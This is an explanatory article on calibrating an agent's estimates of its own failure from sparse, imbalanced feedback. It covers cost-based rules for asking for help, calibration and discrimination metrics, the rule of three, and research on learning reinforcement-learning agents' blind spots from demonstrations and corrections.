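# Calibrating an agent's beliefs about its own failures from sparse, imbalanced feedback

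## Failures, feedback and calibration

An artificial agent is a system that carries out tasks by choosing its own actions, such as a self-driving car, a household robot, or a language model that edits software. Every such agent fails at some tasks. If it can predict which ones, it can ask a person for help with those and do the rest alone. To make these predictions, it needs a failure model, which gives the probability of failure in each situation.

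The agent learns this model from feedback. Each piece of feedback is a label, either "fine" or "failure", that a judge gives to one action or task. The judge may be a person, a program or a language model. A useful agent mostly succeeds, so nearly all the labels are "fine". The base rate, the share of all cases that are failures, may be one in a hundred or far lower, and those few failures provide most of the information about where the agent is weak. Failures may also cluster in failure regions, which are sets of situations where the agent fails much more often than elsewhere. A failure region is a blind spot if the agent cannot detect it because situations needing different actions look the same to it.

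Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks and fails 100 of them, a base rate of 1%. It fails 80 of the 500 long tasks (16%) and 20 of the other 9,500 (0.21%), so the long tasks are a failure region. Asking for help carries a penalty of 1 and failing carries a penalty of 20. Assume for now that help always prevents failure.

### When asking pays

Suppose the agent fails at a task with probability p, and that failing incurs a loss of 20 while asking always incurs a loss of 1. Going ahead alone has an expected loss of 20p, so asking is better when p is above 5%. In general, the agent should ask when the probability of failure exceeds the loss from asking divided by the loss from failure.

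This is a case of a general principle that Elkan (2001) set out for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities for the case at hand. Elkan advised learning those probabilities from the original data and then working out the decision, instead of resampling the data until the rare class is common. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derived the rule for language-model agents in terms of success. An agent should hand a decision to a human when its probability of being right falls below one minus the ratio of the two costs, which is 95% in the invented example.

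Now give the agent two different failure models. The flat model states 1% for every task. No task reaches 5%, so the agent never asks, and its 100 failures cost 2,000. The length model states 16% for long tasks and 0.21% for the rest. With it the agent asks 500 times, pays 500 for the help and another 400 for the 20 failures outside the long tasks, 900 in all. The agent is no better at its work than before. (Asking about everything would cost 10,000.)

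Helpers also make mistakes, which changes the threshold for asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass its work to a more reliable senior one. In this model, the junior should do so at the last step if its own chance of success is below the senior's success rate minus the cost ratio. If the helper in the invented example succeeds 90% of the time, the agent should ask only when its risk of failure is above 15%. Asking about the long tasks then costs 1,500, only slightly less than the 1,600 for doing them alone.

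*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for a robot that has already failed and must either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a human one question first. The human answers correctly 80% of the time, uselessly 15% and wrongly 5%. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is 59%, below which the robot should ask. It falls from 82% when the penalty for asking is small to 24% when the penalty is six times as large. The threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that would misdiagnose a fault should ask even if a better diagnostician might find the fault easy.

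The analysis so far assumes that the stated probability is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also proved that if an agent adds the same error to all its estimates, its expected cost rises with the size of the error. In the invented example, the cost changes in jumps because there are only two kinds of task. Understating the risk of long tasks by 10 points doesn't change the cost, since the stated risk of 6% is still above the threshold. Understating it by 12 points brings the cost back to 2,000. Overstating the risk of ordinary tasks by 5 points puts it at 5.2%, so the agent asks about every task and the cost rises to 10,000.

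### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the cases it gives a 5% chance of failure do fail. Discrimination is how well the model ranks failures above successes, and it depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher stated probability of failure than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

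A model can have either property without the other. The flat model is calibrated, because it gives every task a 1% chance of failure and 1% of tasks fail, but its AUC is 0.5. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite case, using two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke that researchers had checked on two million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overstated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

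Like those doctors, an agent that asks for help when its estimated chance of failure exceeds a fixed threshold needs both a correct ranking of cases by risk and accurate estimates near the threshold.

### Counting errors when failures are rare

Several common measures use a threshold to turn the probabilities into yes-or-no warnings. At a threshold of 5%, the length model gives a warning for all 500 long tasks. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is 80 out of 500, or 16%. Its false alarm rate, the share of successes that trigger a warning, is 420 out of 9,900, or 4.2%. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.27.

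Plain accuracy ranks the length model below a model that always answers "fine" and so catches no failures. The length model is right about 95.6% of tasks, while the other is right about 99%.

The low precision follows from the base rate. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of a test that catches 95% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people, for a disease that 0.55% of people have. Only about one in ten of its positive results are true. Low precision need not matter for an agent that can ask for help. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true one. The length model makes about five needless requests for each useful one, well below that limit.

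F1 does not account for these costs. Suppose a model warns about only 20 tasks, all of which fail. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 20%, and its F1 is 0.33, higher than the length model's 0.27. Yet its total cost is 1,620 (20 for help and 1,600 for missed failures), compared with 900 for the length model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues checked 32 measures for two properties. The first is being "proper", meaning that the measure's expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The second is either being purely statistical or accounting correctly for the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure with neither property.

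Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that AUC can mislead when events are rare, because a model may have a high AUC and very low precision. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUC misleading, since it measures ranking and nobody should expect it to measure anything else. They are right about what AUC measures, but the warning is fair for anyone who treats a high AUC as sufficient reason to use a model. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the length model's AUC unchanged at 0.88, but the model would then give long tasks a probability of 0.16%, and the agent would never ask.

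### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Other measures use the stated probabilities directly. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of failure and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success; lower is better. A reliability diagram sorts cases into bins by stated probability and plots each bin's observed share of failures against its average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between those two quantities, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

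The table applies these measures to five failure models for the invented agent, with ten bins of equal width for ECE.

| Failure model | Long tasks | Other tasks | AUC | Brier score | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Length | 16% | 0.21% | 0.88 | 0.0087 | 0 | 900 |
| Understating | 3.7% | 0.04% | 0.88 | 0.0095 | 0.0078 | 2,000 |
| Overstating | 35% | 0.21% | 0.88 | 0.0105 | 0.0095 | 900 |
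| Inverted | 0.2% | 1.04% | 0.12 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 | 2,000 |

The overstating model has the worst Brier score and the worst ECE of the five, and it saves as much money as the best.

Part of the trouble with the Brier score is its scale. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that predicting the base rate for every task scores the base rate minus its square, which is 0.0099 at a base rate of 1%. A model with no knowledge of individual tasks thus looks nearly perfect, and knowing which tasks are long improves the score by only 0.0012, though it cuts the cost by more than half. At a base rate of 10%, predicting the base rate would score 0.09, which is why Hoessly warns against comparing scores across populations. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, explains that the score equals reliability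 minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the miscalibration, resolution is how far the groups that the model separates differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends on the data alone. The flat and length models both have an uncertainty of 0.0099 and a reliability of zero, so their scores differ only because of resolution.

Squared error also penalizes a miss of 16 points below the truth less than a miss of 19 points above it. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the score can therefore rank a forecast of zero above a sensible small probability for an event that occasionally happens. For the long tasks, the inverted model's forecast of 0.2% scores better than the overstating model's 35%, although only the 35% forecast leads the agent to ask. The Brier score is still proper, so no model can beat the true probabilities in expectation, but it is a poor guide to choosing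 between two models that are both wrong, which is the usual situation.

ECE has a worse defect, which both *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) and *JUCAL* (2026) illustrate. A classifier that predicts the base rate for every case can score zero, even though it cannot tell one case from another. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) describes two further problems that arise when base rates are low. Differences between small probabilities are small in absolute terms, even when one is a hundred times the other. Most predictions also land in a single bin, so ECE does little more than compare the average prediction with the overall rate. The inverted model gets the risks the wrong way round, but both its predictions fall in the lowest bin, where they average almost exactly 1%.

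Matsubara and colleagues showed the first problem on simulated data. They trained a model on data with 1% positives and tested it on data with none, where its predictions were all too high but its ECE was only 0.0094. A correct model on balanced data, whose only error came from sampling noise, had a higher ECE of 0.0138. Their own measure statistically tests each prediction against the outcomes in its bin and reports the percentage that fail, which was 95.5% for the first model and 7.3% for the correct one.

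The calibration intercept and slope come from fitting a line on the scale of log-odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the equation:

log-odds of failure = α + β × (log-odds of the stated probability)

The intercept α should be 0, and a positive value means that the model understates the risk. The slope β should be 1, and a value below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme. The understating model in the table has odds exactly five times too low everywhere. Its slope is 1 and its intercept is ln 5, about 1.6, so the user can repair it by multiplying the odds by five. A slope of 1 alone therefore proves little about calibration, but Stevens and Poppe, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that 30 of 40 papers using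 the slope read it as a measure of calibration. Nobody can fit a slope for the flat model, because its predictions do not vary.

### On average and within a region

Calibration groups cases by the probability the model states, so it does not separate two kinds of task unless the model does. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues distinguish levels of strictness. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. Moderate calibration requires a match at each stated probability. Strong calibration, which they call utopian, requires a match at every combination of the facts the model uses. The flat model meets the mean and moderate standards, even though its 1% is wrong by a factor of 16 for long tasks. To ask well, an agent needs a standard between moderate and strong, with correct probabilities within each region big enough to affect the bill.

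DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a real case in which errors in a model's estimates of its own accuracy cancelled out on average. They inferred these estimates for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, from how often it passed decisions to a human. Its average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. Within single groups of cases, however, the self-estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low, among loan applications, to 27 points too high, among online comments that it had to check for abuse.

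Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) observe in *Calibrate* that the same thing can happen inside one bin of a reliability diagram, where overconfident and underconfident predictions offset each other and the bin sits on the diagonal. Lane describes a remedy, the grouping diagram, which splits each bin into the two groups of cases whose accuracy differs most. For the flat model, it would show one bin with two points, at 16% and 0.21%. The diagram works only if the tester has recorded the relevant feature, here the length of the task. Coverage is the share of cases in which a set of predicted answers contains the true one. A coverage guarantee that holds only on average can hide a bad region in the same way.

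Splitting the data into smaller groups leaves very few failures in each. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a precise calibration curve. If 1% of tasks fail, getting 200 failures takes 20,000 tasks, twice as many as the invented agent has ever done. A test set of 1,000 tasks holds about ten failures, an average of one per bin across ten bins. Eight of them should fall among the 50 long tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29% for the failure rate on long tasks. That interval is wide, but all of it lies above the 5% threshold, so the agent would know to ask. A sample of 300 tasks holds only about 15 long ones. If two of those fail, the interval runs from 2% to 40%, which includes the threshold, so the tester cannot tell whether the agent should ask.

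### What a clean record proves

Sometimes the sample contains no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting new keyhole operations with no complications. If an agent has no failures in 300 tasks, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%.

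Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no harmful answers, so AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough. A clean result soon becomes almost uninformative as harms get rarer. A clean run of 520 prompts is 77% as likely if the rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish between the two. Kaur also lists conditions that no sample size can replace, including that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

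The limit for the whole sample does not apply to its parts. A sample of 300 tasks with no failures contains about 15 long ones. For so few tasks, the exact formula is better than 3/n, and it gives an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate. The true rate of 16% is below that limit, and at that rate 15 long tasks all succeed about 7% of the time. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) properly reports the upper limit for a small clean sample of its own. Its test of an automated evaluator produced no false signals in 20 components, which gives a limit of 13.9%, against a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance.

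Before the agent may do long tasks alone, a tester has to show that it fails less than 5% of them, which takes 59 long tasks without a failure. About one task in 20 is long, so a tester who samples at random needs about 1,180 tasks to get 59 long ones. A tester who already suspects the long tasks can run just those 59.

If the agent uses upper limits in its rule for asking, such as the 18% after 15 clean long tasks, it will ask about every kind of task it has seldom met, including the harmless ones. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits can backfire in this way in later decisions. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, an assumption about the rate made beforehand. Priors meant to express ignorance can lead to different decisions. One that treats all rates as equally likely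 gives 5.9% after 15 successes, so the agent should ask. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 3.1%, so it should go ahead. Winkler and colleagues advise using whatever real information there is. If an earlier version of the agent failed 5 of 50 long tasks and there is no reason to think the new one is better, the pooled figure is 5 in 65, or 7.7%, and the agent should still ask.

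## A first method for learning an agent's blind spots

A tester who already suspects the long tasks can check them with few labels. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such hint and must find its failure regions from feedback. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) treated this as supervised learning, or fitting a model to labeled examples. This is difficult because the labels are unreliable and few of them mark failures. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) extended the method and tested it under weaker assumptions in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*. Two of the researchers had earlier worked on a similar problem for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes.

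### Searching for confident errors

In the earlier paper, *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) looked for "unknown unknowns", errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. One of their classifiers had learned from pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black, so it mistook white dogs for cats. It made these errors with high confidence, so asking for labels only where confidence was low would not have found them.

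Their method has two steps. It first groups cases that have similar features and similar stated confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then spends a limited budget of labels across the groups. After taking one case from each, it keeps choosing the group with the best average yield of errors so far, plus a bonus for groups it has sampled little. (This is a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines.)

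The researchers tested the method on film reviews, product reviews and pet pictures, letting it check up to 20% of the cases under search. Its groups concentrated the errors, lowering the entropy of their distribution over groups (a measure of how evenly they spread) by 32–37% compared with random groups of the same sizes. On the pictures, the search came closer than random sampling to the best possible sequence of choices. It often chose white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the training pictures had lacked, and rarely chose white cats.

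For the invented agent, labeling 200 random tasks finds two failures on average, while labeling 200 long tasks finds 32. But the search can find this pattern only if length is recorded as a feature. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that if no visible feature distinguishes the errors, no method can do better than a blind search.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the search scores each error independently, so it can collect many errors of one kind and give an incomplete picture of the classifier's limits. Their method rewards errors that help explain a sample of the cases expected in use, and it beat the bandit searches on four datasets.

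*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) objects that a confident error does not in itself reveal a defect, because a classifier that is 90% confident should be wrong 10% of the time. The search should look for places where errors are more common than the stated confidence implies. The 500 long tasks are one such place, since the flat model's 1% failure rate implies five failures and they contain 80.

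Ramakrishnan and colleagues give three reasons why these searches do not apply directly to agents. An agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so those situations are not independent samples. Several actions may be acceptable in one situation, whereas a picture has one correct class. Some of an agent's mistakes are catastrophic, so finding rare mistakes matters more.

### One unacceptable state is enough

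A car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles might see an ambulance on a real road as a big white car and keep driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help. The car also can't learn a single correct response, because the ambulance and the white car look the same to it but need different actions. It can still learn to ask for help in this situation.

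To define a blind spot formally, let o be an observation, meaning what the agent perceives, and let π(o) be the action it learned to take there. Let A(s, a) be 0 if action a is acceptable in the real state s, and 1 if it is not. Then

o is a blind spot if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that the agent perceives as o.

Under this definition, if the judge reliably reports whether the agent's action was acceptable, one "failure" label proves that an observation is a blind spot, but no number of "fine" labels can prove that it isn't. For example, if one in 20 of the vehicles that look like big white cars is an ambulance, the agent will meet 20 in a row without an ambulance about 36% of the time.

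The definition also means that a blind-spot model estimates something different from a failure model. "Big white car" is certainly a blind spot, but the agent fails there only one time in 20, and the rule for asking depends on that failure rate. Suppose the invented agent could perceive only whether a task was long. Both kinds of task include some failures, so both would be blind spots, and a perfect blind-spot model would give each a probability of 100%. An agent that asked at every blind spot would then pay 10,000 for help. The problem is smaller if the judge objects only to serious mistakes, because fewer observations then count as blind spots.

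### Two kinds of noise and five kinds of feedback

Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish two reasons a label may mislead the agent. One is state representation noise, which arises because the judge sees the real state and the agent does not. The judge may correctly label one encounter "fine" and the next "failure", and the agent records conflicting labels for what looks like the same situation. All the feedback in their experiments has this noise.

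Action mismatch noise arises when the judge demonstrates the task and the agent compares the judge's actions with its own. The agent records a "failure" whenever they differ, even though both actions may be acceptable. This makes safe situations look like blind spots, the opposite of state representation noise, which makes blind spots look safe.

The experiments compared five kinds of feedback, which differ in who determines the states and in what a label records.

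| Feedback | Source of the states | What the label records | Mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | Random draw | Whether the agent's action is acceptable | No |
| Random, compared | Random draw | Whether the agent's action matches the judge's | Yes |
| Demonstrations, compared | The judge's own play | Whether the agent's action matches the judge's | Yes |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | The judge's own play | As above, but the judge then rules on every mismatch | No |
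| Corrections | The agent's play, until the judge steps in | Whether the agent's action is acceptable | No |

Feedback on randomly chosen states is mainly a baseline for comparison, since people do not naturally give feedback this way. Demonstrations take less effort to provide than corrections, which require someone to watch the agent constantly.

### From labels to a threshold

The method takes three steps to turn these labels into a decision about whether to ask. The first step combines each observation's labels into one estimate using the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates the true labels and the error rates together. For feedback without mismatch noise, the researchers fixed one of those error rates at zero in advance, because a safe observation never receives a "failure" label. The algorithm also estimates the base rate, which is the share of observations that are blind spots.

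The second step trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots among observations the agent has not encountered. It gives more weight to examples whose combined label is more certain. The researchers chose the forest's settings by F1 score in three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the data and tests on the remaining third, in rotation. To train the final model, they held out 30% of the data and repeated the blind-spot examples in the rest until both classes were equally common. This repetition stops the forest from labeling every observation safe, but it also inflates the predicted probabilities of blind spots.

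The third step, which both papers call calibration, tries each possible threshold on the 30% and keeps the one at which the share of predicted blind spots equals the estimated base rate. If the 30% contains 1,000 observations and the estimated base rate is 10%, the chosen threshold leaves 100 observations above it.

This step sets a cut-off but does not calibrate the probabilities. Squaring every probability would move the threshold but leave the same 100 observations above it, so the step cannot show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. It also ignores the penalties for asking and for failing. If the invented agent matched its requests to its base rate of failure, it would ask about 100 tasks. Even if all 100 were long, it would avoid only 16 failures on average, and its total penalty would be 1,780, compared with 900 if it asked about every long task. Matching the base rate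 works well only when the model can identify the failures almost perfectly.

The researchers wanted calibrated estimates for deciding when to ask, but neither paper reports a Brier score, a calibration error or a reliability diagram. Both report F1, reward and the share of time the agent spent asking, and the 2020 version adds AUC and the accuracy of the combined labels. Both papers also use F1 to check the estimated likelihoods, but F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each observation falls.

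### Results in two games

The experiments used two simple video games, each with a "simulator" version for training and a changed version that stood for the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen under a falling fruit. In the simulator, its reward is higher the closer the paddle is to the fruit. In the real version, some fruits on the right half of the screen are bad. The agent should keep away from these, and it gets a reward of -100 for being directly underneath one. It can see where a fruit is but not whether it is bad.

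In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and earns a small bonus for flying high. In the real version, some pipes are copper, and flying high near those brings a penalty of 100. The agent cannot perceive what a pipe is made of.

The judge in both games was a program. The researchers trained another agent on the real version, with all features visible, and used its estimates of future reward to measure how much worse each action was than the best one. A strict judge accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only mistakes above the 95th percentile of severity in Catcher and the 70th in FlappyBird.

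After training, the agent played the real version and asked the judge for the best action wherever its model predicted a blind spot. The table gives F1 on states in Catcher that were absent from the feedback, and the reward in FlappyBird with a lenient judge.

| Feedback | Catcher F1, strict judge | Catcher F1, lenient judge | FlappyBird reward | Share of time asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | 0.994 | 0.700 | – | – |
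| Random, compared | 0.993 | 0.833 | – | – |
| Demonstrations, compared | 0.477 | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Never asking | – | – | −316 | 0% |
| Always asking | – | – | 13 | 100% |

The method found the blind spots almost perfectly with random states and a strict judge. Scores fell by about half with demonstrations or corrections, the kinds of feedback people could realistically give. A lenient judge left fewer blind spots to learn from, and the score for reviewed demonstrations dropped to 0.152.

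In FlappyBird, corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while the agent asked only 14% of the time. With reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than if it had never asked. With a strict judge, the agent did better than never asking under all three realistic kinds of feedback. It earned rewards between −198 and −147 and asked 20% to 25% of the time.

These rewards include no penalty for asking, so an agent that always asks scores best. Judging whether asking 14% of the time is a good rate would require a penalty for each request, as in the invented example.

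Using the Dawid-Skene algorithm to combine the labels helped in most comparisons. With random states in Catcher, the algorithm did much better than a majority vote, which classified most observations as safe because "fine" labels were far more common. When demonstrations came from a lenient judge, it did no better than the vote.

### Why the feedback misses the dangerous states

Reviewing the demonstrations made the results worse, even though it removes wrong labels, because of which states the demonstrations cover. In Catcher, a good player moves away from a bad fruit, so the demonstrations contain no states close to one. When the fruit is still at a distance, the judge moves away from it while the agent would have moved closer, and the agent records a mismatch.

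If nobody reviews the mismatch, the agent treats the distant state as a blind spot. It asks for help there, the judge tells it to move away, and it never gets near the fruit. If a lenient judge reviews the mismatch, the judge rules that the agent's action was acceptable, since one step toward a distant fruit does little harm. The agent then moves closer without asking for help and reaches states for which it has no labels, which the wrong labels had accidentally kept it away from.

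Reviewing also leaves very few "failure" labels, which makes the estimated base rate, and therefore the threshold, less accurate. This is one reason the agent asked only 5% of the time in FlappyBird. In that game, the judge's demonstrations start by flying low near copper pipes. The review counts the agent's different action in those first states as safe, so the agent doesn't ask, flies high and takes the penalty.

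Corrections follow the agent's own path, so they cover more of the states it will meet. But a good judge steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous states, so if the agent later starts a round close to a bad fruit, it has no labels for that position either.

Both problems are biases in where the labels come from, and collecting more labels in the same way does not remove them. For example, 10,000 demonstrations by a careful driver may contain no skids, in which case the agent would learn nothing from them about how it would handle a skid.

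### Repairing the feedback

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried a different fix for each kind of feedback. For corrections, they first tested whether the missing states were causing the problem. To do this, they let the agent keep playing without interruption while the judge only recorded labels, which would be unsafe outside a simulation. The resulting model was much better at deciding when to ask.

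They then tried to get a similar result safely. The agent used the corrections to estimate how its actions changed what it perceived. It used this estimate to predict where it would have gone if the judge had not stepped in, and copied each "failure" label to the next few predicted states. In Catcher, the agent then did about as well as it had with uninterrupted play. In FlappyBird, its reward moved closer to the reward from always asking. A copied label can be wrong if the predicted state is safe, but a few such errors only make the agent ask more often than it needs to.

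To fix the problem with demonstrations, the researchers added growing numbers of corrections to an initial 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird. The corrections exposed the agent to states that the demonstrator had avoided, and the reward rose in both games. A short period of supervised practice may therefore help more than a long series of further demonstrations.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

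The 2020 version also tested imperfect demonstrations. In the original experiments, the judge always demonstrated the best action. In the new ones, it chose at random among the acceptable actions, which produced more mismatches and might be expected to make the labels worse. The table compares the two settings in Catcher after 50,000 labels. Accuracy is the share of combined labels that were correct.

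| Demonstrations | Accuracy of combined labels | AUC | Reward | Share of time asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best actions only | 48% | 0.60 | 45 | 29% |
| Any acceptable action | 93% | 0.96 | −10 | 15% |

Imperfect demonstrations gave much better labels than perfect ones. With a perfect demonstrator, the agent and the judge always agree on some safe observations and sometimes differ on others. The algorithm separated the observations with no mismatches from the rest, so it grouped many safe observations with the blind spots. With an imperfect demonstrator, some mismatches occur everywhere, but they are clearly more frequent at blind spots.

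The better model, trained on imperfect demonstrations, nevertheless earned less than the other one. The algorithm had underestimated the base rate of blind spots, so the matching rule set the threshold too high and the agent asked too rarely. When the researchers supplied the true base rate, which no agent would know in practice, the better model earned much more than the other. Its excellent ranking had not been enough to make the agent ask when it should, as with the length model's probabilities divided by 100.

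As a remedy, the researchers used a third of the labels for perfect demonstrations, to estimate the base rate, and the rest for imperfect ones, to find the blind spots. This improved the reward because perfect demonstrations lead to a high estimate of the base rate, which makes the agent cautious. An agent with calibrated probabilities of failure could use the costs directly to decide how cautious to be, and the 2020 version lists such a cost-based decision as future work.

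A poor model can still get a high reward in these tests. An agent whose own training had been cut short, and which asked for help 51% of the time, earned the highest reward in this set of experiments, 54. Part of its advantage came from the game, since an agent that is bad at moving under fruit also does less harm when the fruit is bad.

### Limits and later work

All this evidence comes from two small games in which programs acted as judges. People react late, so the agent may attribute a correction to the wrong action. Few people would supply 50,000 labels. The method also requires the same observation to recur many times. When measurements are continuous, observations rarely repeat exactly, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar ones first.

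The agent must also be able to perceive features that correlate with its blind spots. The car cannot recognize an ambulance, but it may perceive size and color, and the method works to the extent that these correlate with ambulances. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances. The agent can learn to hand over control for those but will keep driving past the rest.

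That paper also dropped the assumption that the judge is perfect. In its driving game, the agent has blind spots around ambulances and the human has blind spots around trucks. The method first finds features that help predict the human's actions but that the agent had learned to ignore. When the human and the agent act differently, it labels the state an agent blind spot if one of those features is present, and otherwise attributes the mismatch to human error. It then trains one model for the agent and one for the human, and whoever has the lower predicted risk takes control.

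In both of the paper's test games, this method earned nearly as much reward as the best possible way of sharing control. The search for relevant features was essential because the trees were green in the simulator and red in the real version. Without the search, the method mistook red trees for a sign of danger and always gave control to the human. Comparing two predicted risks makes calibration more important, because a model that overestimates one party's risk gives control to the other too often. The paper reports rewards and how often each party had control, but no measure of calibration.

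*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) presents a method that infers from an agent's behavior which features it cannot perceive. In one test, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not tell the colors apart, and the method inferred this from the agent's actions. When 30% of the actions were random, a version of the method that did not account for noise inferred blind spots that did not exist, a mistake that action mismatches also cause.

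A later paper, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), also let the agent choose what feedback to ask for. It trained a random forest to predict harmful side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase. The method groups similar states, as Lakkaraju's search does, and asks more questions in groups where recent answers contradicted the model's predictions. It also chooses the form of each question, taking into account how much effort an answer requires and how likely the person is to give one. When each form was tested alone, corrections reduced harm with the least feedback, and comparing actions with demonstrations was less effective. The best order for combining these two forms varied by task. Most of the feedback was again simulated, although one of the four tests used recordings of people playing an Atari game.

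*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the agent can't consult an expert during training. The agent masters its training tasks alone, then meets unfamiliar ones and must decide at each step whether to act or hand control to an expert. Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty, and the score averages results over a range of penalty sizes, so always asking is no longer automatically the best strategy. To choose between strategies before the expert is available, the researchers use the trained agent as the expert and a half-trained copy as the novice.

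The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, training more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. The researchers attribute this shortfall to the simple kinds of policy the methods used.

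## When failures go unreported or are reported wrongly

In the two games, a program labeled the agent's actions throughout. Users of a real agent report failures less reliably. A few complain when a task goes wrong, but most say nothing, and the log records their silence as "fine". Judges also make the opposite mistake and report a failure when the task succeeded. Either mistake distorts the failure rates that the agent learns.

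### Silence as a label

Suppose users report one failure in five and never report a success. They report 16 of the 80 failures among the long tasks, so long tasks appear to fail 3.2% of the time. They report four failures among the other 9,500 tasks, an apparent failure rate of 0.04%. Both rates are below the 5% threshold, so the agent never asks.

Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabeled examples. Here the positives are the reported failures, and the unlabeled examples are the silent tasks, a mixture of successes and unreported failures. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what a model learns from such data. Let x be what the agent knows about a task, let y be 1 if the task fails, and let s be 1 if someone reports it. Since users report only failures,

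P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

If every failure has the same chance c of being reported, the last factor is c, and the learned probability is c times the true one. The AUC stays the same, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Dividing every probability by c corrects the error. Multiplying the threshold by c is equivalent, and here it means the agent asks when the learned probability is above 1%. Without either correction, the agent asks about long tasks only if users report more than 31% of failures.

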